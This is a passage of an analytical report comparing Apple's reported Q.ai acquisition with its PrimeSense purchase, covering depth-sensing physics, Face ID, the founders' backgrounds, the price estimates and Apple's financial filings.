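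*Vertical Dynamic Deflection Measurement in Concrete Beams with the Microsoft Kinect* gives a focal length of 6 mm and pixels 5.2 micrometres wide. The gap was about 75 mm. Suppose the reference surface is 2 m away and a dot has shifted by 0.225 mm, or about 43 pixels. The distance is then

Z = 2,000 / (1 + 2,000 × 0.225 / (6 × 75)) = 1,000 mm

If the surface is 1 m away and moves back by 1 cm, the dot shifts by a little under one pixel. At 3 m, the same movement shifts it by only about a tenth of a pixel.

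This is why the sensor becomes less precise with distance. In Khoshelham and Oude Elberink's calibration, the smallest depth difference Kinect could record was about 3 mm at 1 m, but 7 cm at 5 m, the limit of its range. Strong light made the dots hard to detect, and shiny surfaces left gaps in the data.

### Fitting the sensor into a phone

The Kinect bar was about 28 cm wide and needed more power than an ordinary USB port supplied. A phone has only a few centimetres above the screen for the laser and camera, and it runs on a small battery. Shrinking the sensor also makes the dots shift less. If the gap between laser and camera and the focal length were both a third of Kinect's, the dots would shift only a ninth as far for the same change in distance.

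A phone regains some of that precision because it measures from much closer. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives 25 to 50 cm as the best distance, while a Kinect player might stand 2 m away. If both cameras detected equally small shifts, the smallest measurable difference in depth would be about 11 mm for Kinect at 2 m and about 2 mm for the smaller sensor at 30 cm. That is still coarse for the shape of a nose, so Apple probably also needed a camera that could detect smaller shifts.

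Before the sale, PrimeSense had already developed a smaller sensor called Capri, which it showed publicly in January 2013. The company said Capri was ten times smaller than its predecessor, 50 times better at coping with surrounding light, and small enough for a phone. A larger version of the technology was already in millions of homes when Apple bought it.

Face ID came out four years later on the iPhone X, with a dot projector, an infrared camera and a flood illuminator, which lights the whole face with infrared. The projector casts more than 30,000 invisible dots, according to Apple (2017). Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) explains that the phone first makes sure the user's eyes are open and directed at it, then records a depth map from the dots and a flat infrared image. A neural network turns both into a mathematical description of the face and compares it with the one stored when the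 owner set up the phone.

Apple says it used over a billion images to develop the matching networks. Another network checks for photos and masks, and each phone projects its own random pattern to make forgery harder.

### How much of Face ID came from PrimeSense

Press accounts differ widely on how much PrimeSense contributed to Face ID. Biometric Update calls its dot-projection method "a foundation" for Face ID. Bloomberg wrote in January 2026 that Apple had bought the startup to develop Face ID, but Apple gave no reason at the time, so this may be hindsight. ISRAEL21c's *Micro-robots could deliver drugs to brain and organs* says PrimeSense developed Face ID before the sale, which doesn't fit the timeline, since Face ID appeared four years after the sale.

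The engineers' careers are better evidence. The Star's *Former Apple engineers launch 'visual brain' to help robots see* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Shpunt, Yuval Gerson and Arman Hajati played a major role in building Face ID's depth sensing. Of the three, only Shpunt and Gerson came from PrimeSense. CTech's *An Israeli-Iranian founding team, $107 million, and a bet on the future* reports that Hajati became a lead system architect at Apple. Weizmann Magazine adds that Apple kept most of PrimeSense's employees.

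Apple's paper on Face ID security doesn't mention PrimeSense. Much of what it describes, including the phone's processor, the protected storage for face data and the billion training images, came from work Apple did after buying PrimeSense or separately from that purchase. In 2015 Apple also bought Faceshift, a Swiss company that tracked facial expressions. It reportedly bought the Israeli face-recognition startup RealFace in early 2017, probably too late to have much influence on the iPhone X's hardware.

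No public source shows exactly who contributed what to Face ID. Most likely, PrimeSense provided the basic method for measuring depth and several of the people who refined it, while Apple developed most of the software that recognises a face. The work on Kinect was divided similarly, with Microsoft writing the software that tracked players' bodies, although PrimeSense had tracking software of its own.

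That weakens the comparison with Q.ai, whose hardest task is turning the signal into the right words.

### The founders' careers

Maizels studied for a master's degree at the Weizmann Institute under Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. His thesis was on error correction, which recovers a message from a damaged signal.

It is unclear how long he worked at Apple after the PrimeSense sale. Ynetnews reports that he founded Q.ai in 2022 "shortly after leaving Apple", which suggests he stayed about eight years. But ISRAEL21c reports that he co-founded Bionaut Labs, a medical-robot company, in 2017. He could have done that while still at Apple, although he already referred to Apple as "they" in a 2014 interview with Weizmann Magazine. Patent Leaderboard lists nine of his patents under Apple, the last from 2020, but these may cover older work, since his co-inventors include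 PrimeSense's founders and a patent office can take years to grant a patent.

Five of those patents, all titled "Method and system for object reconstruction", also name the optics researchers Zeev Zalevsky and Javier Garcia. In 2009, Zalevsky, Garcia and colleagues published a method for picking up speech and heartbeats from laser speckle. Long before he founded Q.ai, therefore, Maizels had a link to people who worked on its kind of sensing, though there is no public evidence that the idea for the company came from them.

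In 2024, while running Q.ai in secret, Maizels was chairman of NewMoo, a startup that grows milk protein in plants. The company biography in AgriTechTomorrow's *NewMoo Creates Casein in Plants for Crafting Moo-Free Cheese* (2024) mentions PrimeSense but not Q.ai.

Wexler's background may be more relevant to Q.ai than Face ID is. He won the Marr Prize, a leading award in computer vision, and led research and development at OrCam, according to UploadVR and GV. OrCam makes a small camera that clips onto glasses and reads text aloud to people with poor sight. Q.ai faced similar limits on size, heat and battery life.

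GV says Barliya worked on self-driving systems and on lunar spacecraft at SpaceIL, the Israeli non-profit whose lander crashed on the Moon in 2019, but doesn't describe his role in either. Globes lists him as Q.ai's chief operating officer.

Shpunt, who designed PrimeSense's first sensor, isn't one of Q.ai's founders. He and Gerson left Apple and, with Hajati, started Lyte, which makes sensors for robots. So the argument that the same people will repeat their success depends mainly on Maizels.

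Globes quotes Shochat making that argument. When he saw PrimeSense's body-tracking demo in 2009, he was certain it was a fake, and he had the same reaction to Q.ai's prototype years later. He concluded that when someone makes science fiction real once, investors should "bet on them doing it again". A founder's record is some evidence, especially in hardware, where many startups never reach mass production. But Maizels also co-founded Bionaut, which has yet to have a success like Kinect. BioscienceLA's *Team behind Apple’s Face ID develops tiny robots to deliver drugs* reports that Bionaut raised $43.2 million for its first clinical trials. Medical devices take many years to develop, so Bionaut isn't a failure, but it makes his record more mixed than Shochat's rule implies.

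### Where the comparison holds

PrimeSense and Q.ai take the same general approach. A small device shines light on a person, a common type of camera chip records the reflection, and software works out what the person is doing. Apple already knows how to make such parts by the million. Its devices have also shone infrared lasers on people's faces every day for nine years, with the safety testing that requires.

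The physics is different, however. Face ID works out the shape of a face by projecting a known pattern of dots and detecting where they land. Q.ai's speckle method detects much smaller movements but doesn't measure distance. Apple therefore couldn't get Q.ai's signal just by moving the Face ID sensor to an earbud.

| | PrimeSense, 2013 | Q.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at sale | About eight years | About four years |
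| Product on the market | Kinect, more than 10 million sold by March 2011 | None |
| Outside tests | Yes, including range and accuracy | None published |
| Smaller version | Shown publicly | Described in patents |
| Reported price | About $350 million | $1.6 billion to nearly $2 billion |

Before Apple bought PrimeSense, anyone could buy a Kinect and test it. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink did so in 2012 and found that its random error rose from a few millimetres at close range to about 4 cm at 5 m. The main uncertainty was whether Apple could make the sensor small and precise enough and find a good use for it. Outsiders don't know whether the basic function of Q.ai's technology works for ordinary people, although Apple presumably tested it privately.

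The difference may also affect how long a product takes. Apple announced Face ID three years and nearly ten months after it confirmed the PrimeSense purchase. The same interval would put a Q.ai product in November 2029. In 2012 Apple bought AuthenTec, whose fingerprint sensors were already on sale, and it launched its Touch ID fingerprint reader about a year later. Q.ai's hardware may be closer to production than its secrecy suggests, but these two cases give little reason to expect dictation in the first camera AirPods or smart glasses.

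### One face or thousands of words

Face ID checks only whether the face in front of the phone belongs to its owner. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million. Its security paper gives no rate for wrongly rejecting the owner, but the owner can easily correct that mistake by looking again or entering a passcode.

Apple can adjust Face ID to favour the less harmful mistake, so the phone stays locked when a match is doubtful. A dictation system has no such safe option, because it has to choose among thousands of words and leaving one out is also an error.

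A silent-speech system also makes far more decisions than Face ID, so the same error rate would produce more mistakes. If both got 2% of their decisions wrong, someone who unlocks a phone 80 times a day would have to look again once or twice a day, while someone who mouths 150 words a minute would get three wrong words every minute.

Face ID also has an easier signal to work with. A face keeps much the same shape from day to day, and the phone updates its stored description as the owner grows a beard or changes their make-up. The user holds still in front of the sensor for a moment, and then it can switch off. A silent-speech sensor has to follow quick movements for the length of a sentence, often while the wearer is walking.

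The comparison with Face ID fits some of Q.ai's other ideas much better. Checking that the right person is wearing an earbud and detecting whether the wearer has started to speak are both yes-or-no decisions. Recognising a few silent commands would fall between these and dictation, since the device could ignore any movement it didn't recognise with confidence. Face ID is therefore reasonable evidence that Apple could turn Q.ai's sensor into a security or wake-up feature, but much weaker evidence for silent dictation.

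### The purchase that led to nothing visible

Apple's purchase of InVisage became public on 9 November 2017, six days after the iPhone X went on sale. InVisage, a Californian startup founded in 2006, had developed a new kind of camera sensor, coated with a film of quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb light very efficiently. The company said the film could capture 90 to 95% of the light that reached it, compared with about 25% for ordinary phone sensors of the time. It also said the sensor could record the whole image at once instead of line by line, so moving objects wouldn't look distorted.

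Like Q.ai, InVisage looked promising because it had an unusual optical technology, well-known investors and an obvious place in Apple's products. It had also shown more in public than Q.ai, including sample images, and had won industry awards. In 2013 it expected devices with its sensors to start shipping the following year, but it never became a major supplier of phone cameras. Nine years after buying InVisage, Apple has not announced a product that uses the film.

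That doesn't prove the purchase failed. Apple may have used InVisage's engineers or patents in cameras without saying so, or may still be developing the technology. It may also have found that the film was too expensive or wore out too quickly. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, which is why failed purchases attract little attention. Articles about Q.ai mention PrimeSense rather than InVisage because Face ID is well known.

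Two hand-picked cases can't show how often Apple's sensor purchases lead to important products. That would require a complete list of the purchases and a record of what became of each technology inside Apple, and Apple publishes neither. The cases do show that an early lack of products means little. In the summer of 2017, more than three years after buying PrimeSense, Apple had still not announced a product known to use PrimeSense's sensor, and it has owned Q.ai for only ten months.

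## The reported price and Apple's other large purchases

Apple reportedly paid at least four times as much for Q.ai as it had for PrimeSense. Neither Apple nor Q.ai has confirmed a price, so the estimates come from unnamed sources and a few indirect clues in Apple's accounts.

### Where the figures came from

The Financial Times reported a price of close to $2 billion, while Nellis of Reuters gave $1.6 billion, citing a single source. In Israeli coverage, CTech put $1.5 billion in its headlines, and Ynetnews cited an unattributed estimate of "more than $1.5 billion." Reuters' $1.6 billion would also fit that wording, so the Israeli figure may not be independent evidence.

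Most other outlets repeated one of these reports. Engadget's *Apple acquires Q.ai for a reported $2 billion* relies on the Financial Times, as does Globes. JNS's *Apple buys Israeli startup in its second-largest deal* gives both main figures. Israel Desks' *Apple acquires Israeli startup Q.ai, valued at appx USD1.6b* is about Meitar, the law firm that advised Q.ai on the sale, but it credits the lower figure to Reuters and the higher one to "other market sources", not to the firm.

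The version of Nellis's story that includes the Financial Times figure says that Reuters "could independently verify" it. The word "not" is almost certainly missing. News agencies routinely write that they could not verify a competitor's scoop, and Reuters is very unlikely to have confirmed a price of nearly $2 billion while also publishing a price of $1.6 billion.

### How one deal can have two prices

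The two main figures are about $400 million apart, but both could be correct. A buyer may pay part of the price in cash and part in shares, and may promise more money if the acquired company reaches certain milestones. It may also give employees stock that they keep only if they stay several years. One source might count only what shareholders receive at the start, while another counts everything.

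When Apple bought the headphone maker Beats in 2014, it announced a total of $3 billion, made up of a purchase price of about $2.6 billion and about $400 million that would vest over time. Someone who knew only about the first part would have reported about $2.6 billion. The reported prices for Q.ai also differ by about $400 million, but nobody has reported how Apple structured that deal. One of the sources may simply be wrong.

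The reported price is sometimes a valuation of the whole company, which can be more than the buyer pays. OpenAI's purchase of io valued the hardware startup at about $6.5 billion, but OpenAI already owned 23% of it, so it paid about $5 billion, in its own shares.

### Clues in Apple's accounts

Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March, the quarterly report covering the purchase, does not name Q.ai or list acquisitions on a separate line. Companies have to give details of a purchase only if it is material to their accounts, and $2 billion is about half a percent of Apple's $371 billion in total assets.

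Until fiscal 2022, Apple's cash-flow statement had a separate line for acquisitions. Apple now includes them under "Other" investing activities, with items such as stakes in private companies. The totals cover the fiscal year to date, starting around the end of September, so subtracting each total from the next gives the amount for a single quarter. The table combines the January to March figures with those in Apple's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter before and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter after.

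| Quarter | "Other" investing outflow, fiscal 2026 | Same quarter, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October to December | $154 million | $603 million |
| January to March | $1,430 million | $32 million |
| April to June | $196 million | $340 million |

The jump in the quarter of the purchase is hard to explain without Q.ai. But readers can't work out the exact price from it, because the line is a net total that may include other deals, and money coming in would reduce it. Companies also subtract any cash held by the business they buy from the payment they report. If Apple paid $1.5 billion for a company with $70 million in the bank, the payment would appear as $1,430 million.

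This fits the lower reports better than the Financial Times figure. If the higher price is right, Apple probably paid more than $500 million of it in some other way. It doesn't seem to have used newly issued shares. Apple issued $878 million of stock in the quarter, only $53 million more than a year earlier, and employee share purchases probably account for most of both amounts. A large second cash payment by the end of June also looks unlikely, because the outflow in the following quarter was small.

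The rest could be stock that employees earn by staying, or payments due later. Retention stock would be very hard to see in Apple's accounts, because US accounting rules treat it as pay for future work and spread the expense over the years employees must stay. Over four years, $400 million would come to $25 million a quarter, compared with Apple's total stock compensation of $3.5 billion for January to March.

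Apple's intangible assets, a category that can include purchased patents, also rose by nearly $13 billion before depreciation in the six months to March, but this doesn't show what Apple paid for Q.ai. The increase is many times larger than any reported price for the company, and *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the full-year increase mainly to licensed assets, which grew from $16.1 billion to $29.6 billion. The filings don't specify what Apple licensed.

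Apple (2026) announced its results for the full fiscal year on 2 November without mentioning the purchase.

### Second only to Beats

JNS and Engadget both wrote that Q.ai would be Apple's second-largest acquisition if the Financial Times figure was correct. The next-largest known deal is Apple's $1 billion purchase of Intel's smartphone modem business in 2019, according to *Apple Makes Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* (2026). Q.ai cost more than that even at the Israeli estimate, so it ranks second whichever figure is correct.

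Adjusting for inflation doesn't change the order. The US consumer price index was about 238 when Apple announced the Beats deal in May 2014 and about 325 in January 2026, so the price of Beats in 2026 dollars is

$3.0 billion × 325 / 238 ≈ $4.1 billion

| Purchase | Year | Price at the time | Price in January 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats | 2014 | $3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Q.ai | 2026 | $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion | The same |
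| Intel's modem business | 2019 | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |

After adjusting for inflation, Q.ai therefore cost about 37% to 49% as much as Beats. The ranking covers only companies and business units, so it leaves out the patents Apple helped buy in 2011 from Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms manufacturer. Apple contributed about $2.6 billion to that purchase, in which a group of companies bought some 6,000 patents.

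Both of the other large purchases came with working products. Beats sold popular headphones and ran a streaming service, which became the basis for Apple Music. Intel's modems were already in iPhones, but Apple didn't release a phone with its own modem until February 2025, more than five years after it announced the Intel deal.

### The price per employee

About 100 people worked at Q.ai, so the two main reports imply

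$1.6 billion / 100 = $16 million per employee

$2 billion / 100 = $20 million per employee

The Israeli estimate gives $15 million. PitchBook's less reliable headcount of 270 would lower the range to between about $6 million and $7 million.

Any of these figures is high compared with Apple's earlier deals. Apple paid roughly $455,000 per employee for Intel's modem business, which came with about 2,200 people. PrimeSense had about 140 employees after its 2012 layoffs, and if it still had that many a year later, Apple paid about $2.5 million per employee.

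We can't work out what the staff received from these averages, because investors own part of a startup and founders usually hold far more stock than an engineer who joined later. A Globes headline put Q.ai's founders and employees' share at $1 billion, or $10 million each if they had split it equally, which they almost certainly didn't.

Comparing the price with the money Q.ai raised is less useful because the funding figures are uncertain. If Q.ai raised about $100 million in total, as later estimates suggest, Apple paid 15 to 20 times that amount. If it raised $25 million, PitchBook's figure, Apple paid 60 to 80 times as much. Neither ratio is the investors' return, which depends on how much of the company they owned.

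### Apple's habit of small purchases

Apple usually buys small companies, often for a team or a technology it can add to its own products. Cook told shareholders in 2021 that Apple had bought about 100 companies in six years. eWeek's *Apple Boosts AI Ambitions With $2B Q.ai Acquisition* calls a deal this large "a rarity", and Bloomberg described the purchase as one of Apple's few recent notable takeovers.

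Apple's accounts support that description. The "Other" line under investing activities came to $975 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, so all of Apple's acquisitions in that period together cost less than Q.ai, unless incoming cash offset a large purchase.

Apple paid an unusually high price for a company at such an early stage, but in most other ways Q.ai is a typical Apple purchase. It had a small staff, no public product and a technology that might fit into devices Apple already sells. Beats was more unusual, because Apple bought a famous brand and kept selling headphones under that name.

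Apple can easily afford Q.ai. It spent $45.77 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, up 32% on the year before, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026). The price of Q.ai equals 13 to 16 days of that spending. It is also about 1.5% or less of Apple's free cash flow for the year. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) contrasts that cash flow with rivals' spending on data centres. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on data centres and equipment in the three months to August, or more than $2 billion a week, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

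Apple's rivals have made larger AI deals. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. A month later Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, without taking ownership of the company.

Saleem's *Apple Makes One Of Its Largest Ever Acquisitions* compares the Q.ai deal to Meta's habit of buying technology it expects to need. Meta's most similar purchase was CTRL-labs, a startup that read hand movements from electrical signals in the wrist. Meta bought it in 2019 for a reported $500 million to $1 billion, though Ynetnews describes the deal as recent. The startup's work led to the Neural Band, which went on sale six years later. Apple paid more for Q.ai, even after adjusting for inflation, although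 CTRL-labs had publicly demonstrated its technology.

### Patents, people or rivals

The patents alone are unlikely to explain the price. Q.ai had at least 18 US patents by June 2025, so Apple would have paid about $83 million to $111 million for each. The Nortel patents cost about $750,000 each. Q.ai had other applications pending, and one essential patent can be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. But Q.ai's main European claims require a laser and a speckle pattern, which leaves competitors free to use radio or electrodes, and Apple had already applied for a patent on a different laser method.

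Apple wanted the team. It kept the founders and staff, and Srouji welcomed having "Aviad at the helm" in his statement. The founders' record with PrimeSense and OrCam would be valuable to any company making small sensors. But Apple has cheaper ways to hire a startup's staff. In its deals with Sonera and Huxe, it took on people and technology without buying either company. If Apple had wanted only the engineers, it could have paid them very generously for much less than $16 million each.

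The cost of replacing the recordings that Q.ai used to train its software also doesn't explain the price. If each hour of recorded speech costs $100 for the speaker, equipment and supervision, 5,000 hours would cost $500,000, and a collection as large as Tacit's 80,000 hours would cost $8 million.

Q.ai had already combined the sensor, recordings and software, and Apple couldn't easily have bought that work elsewhere. Starting from its own laser design, Apple might have needed several years to reach the same point, and it might have failed. Avoiding that delay and risk seems the best explanation for the price, though this assumes that Q.ai's technology worked well in private.

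The third possibility is that Apple bought Q.ai partly to keep it away from competitors. Newsquawk's *Apple (AAPL) acquires Israeli start-up Q.AI as it races Meta and Google* repeats the Financial Times' framing of the deal as part of a race to build AI devices. Google's investment arms owned part of Q.ai, so people connected to one rival already knew the company well. The founders had also hired an investment bank to find a buyer, and banks usually approach several companies.

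Competition from other buyers would help explain why the price was so high soon after investors had refused to provide $200 million. A startup that has failed to raise money normally has little bargaining power if only one company wants to buy it. However, no report names another bidder, and Apple's private tests may have gone well enough to justify the price on their own. The purchase also didn't stop rivals from developing similar technology, as Tacit raised most of its money afterwards and Meta can continue with its own sensors.

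Q.ai's investors say the technology is extraordinary, which is a simpler explanation. GV wrote that a bet of this size by Apple signals something "truly generational", according to Fintool. Tom Hulme, a managing partner at GV, told Ynetnews that the technology could reach billions of people. Both statements came after GV had profited from the sale, and a successful investment helps a venture firm attract founders and raise its next fund. GV's argument is also circular, because it uses the high price as evidence of the technology's value.

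The price is better evidence of what Apple's managers believed, since they could presumably test the prototype before signing. But they didn't need to be confident that it would succeed. Apple's wearables, home products and accessories bring in about $36 billion a year. If silent speech raised those sales by 5%, and the extra sales earned the 39% gross margin that Apple makes on its products overall, the added gross profit would be

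$36 billion × 5% × 39% ≈ $0.7 billion a year

Over ten years that comes to about $7 billion. Even a one-in-four chance of that outcome would be worth about $1.75 billion, before subtracting development costs and discounting for the delay. So Apple could rationally have paid the reported price while expecting the project to fail. Apple has abandoned more expensive projects, including an electric car it dropped in 2024 after reportedly spending over $10 billion.
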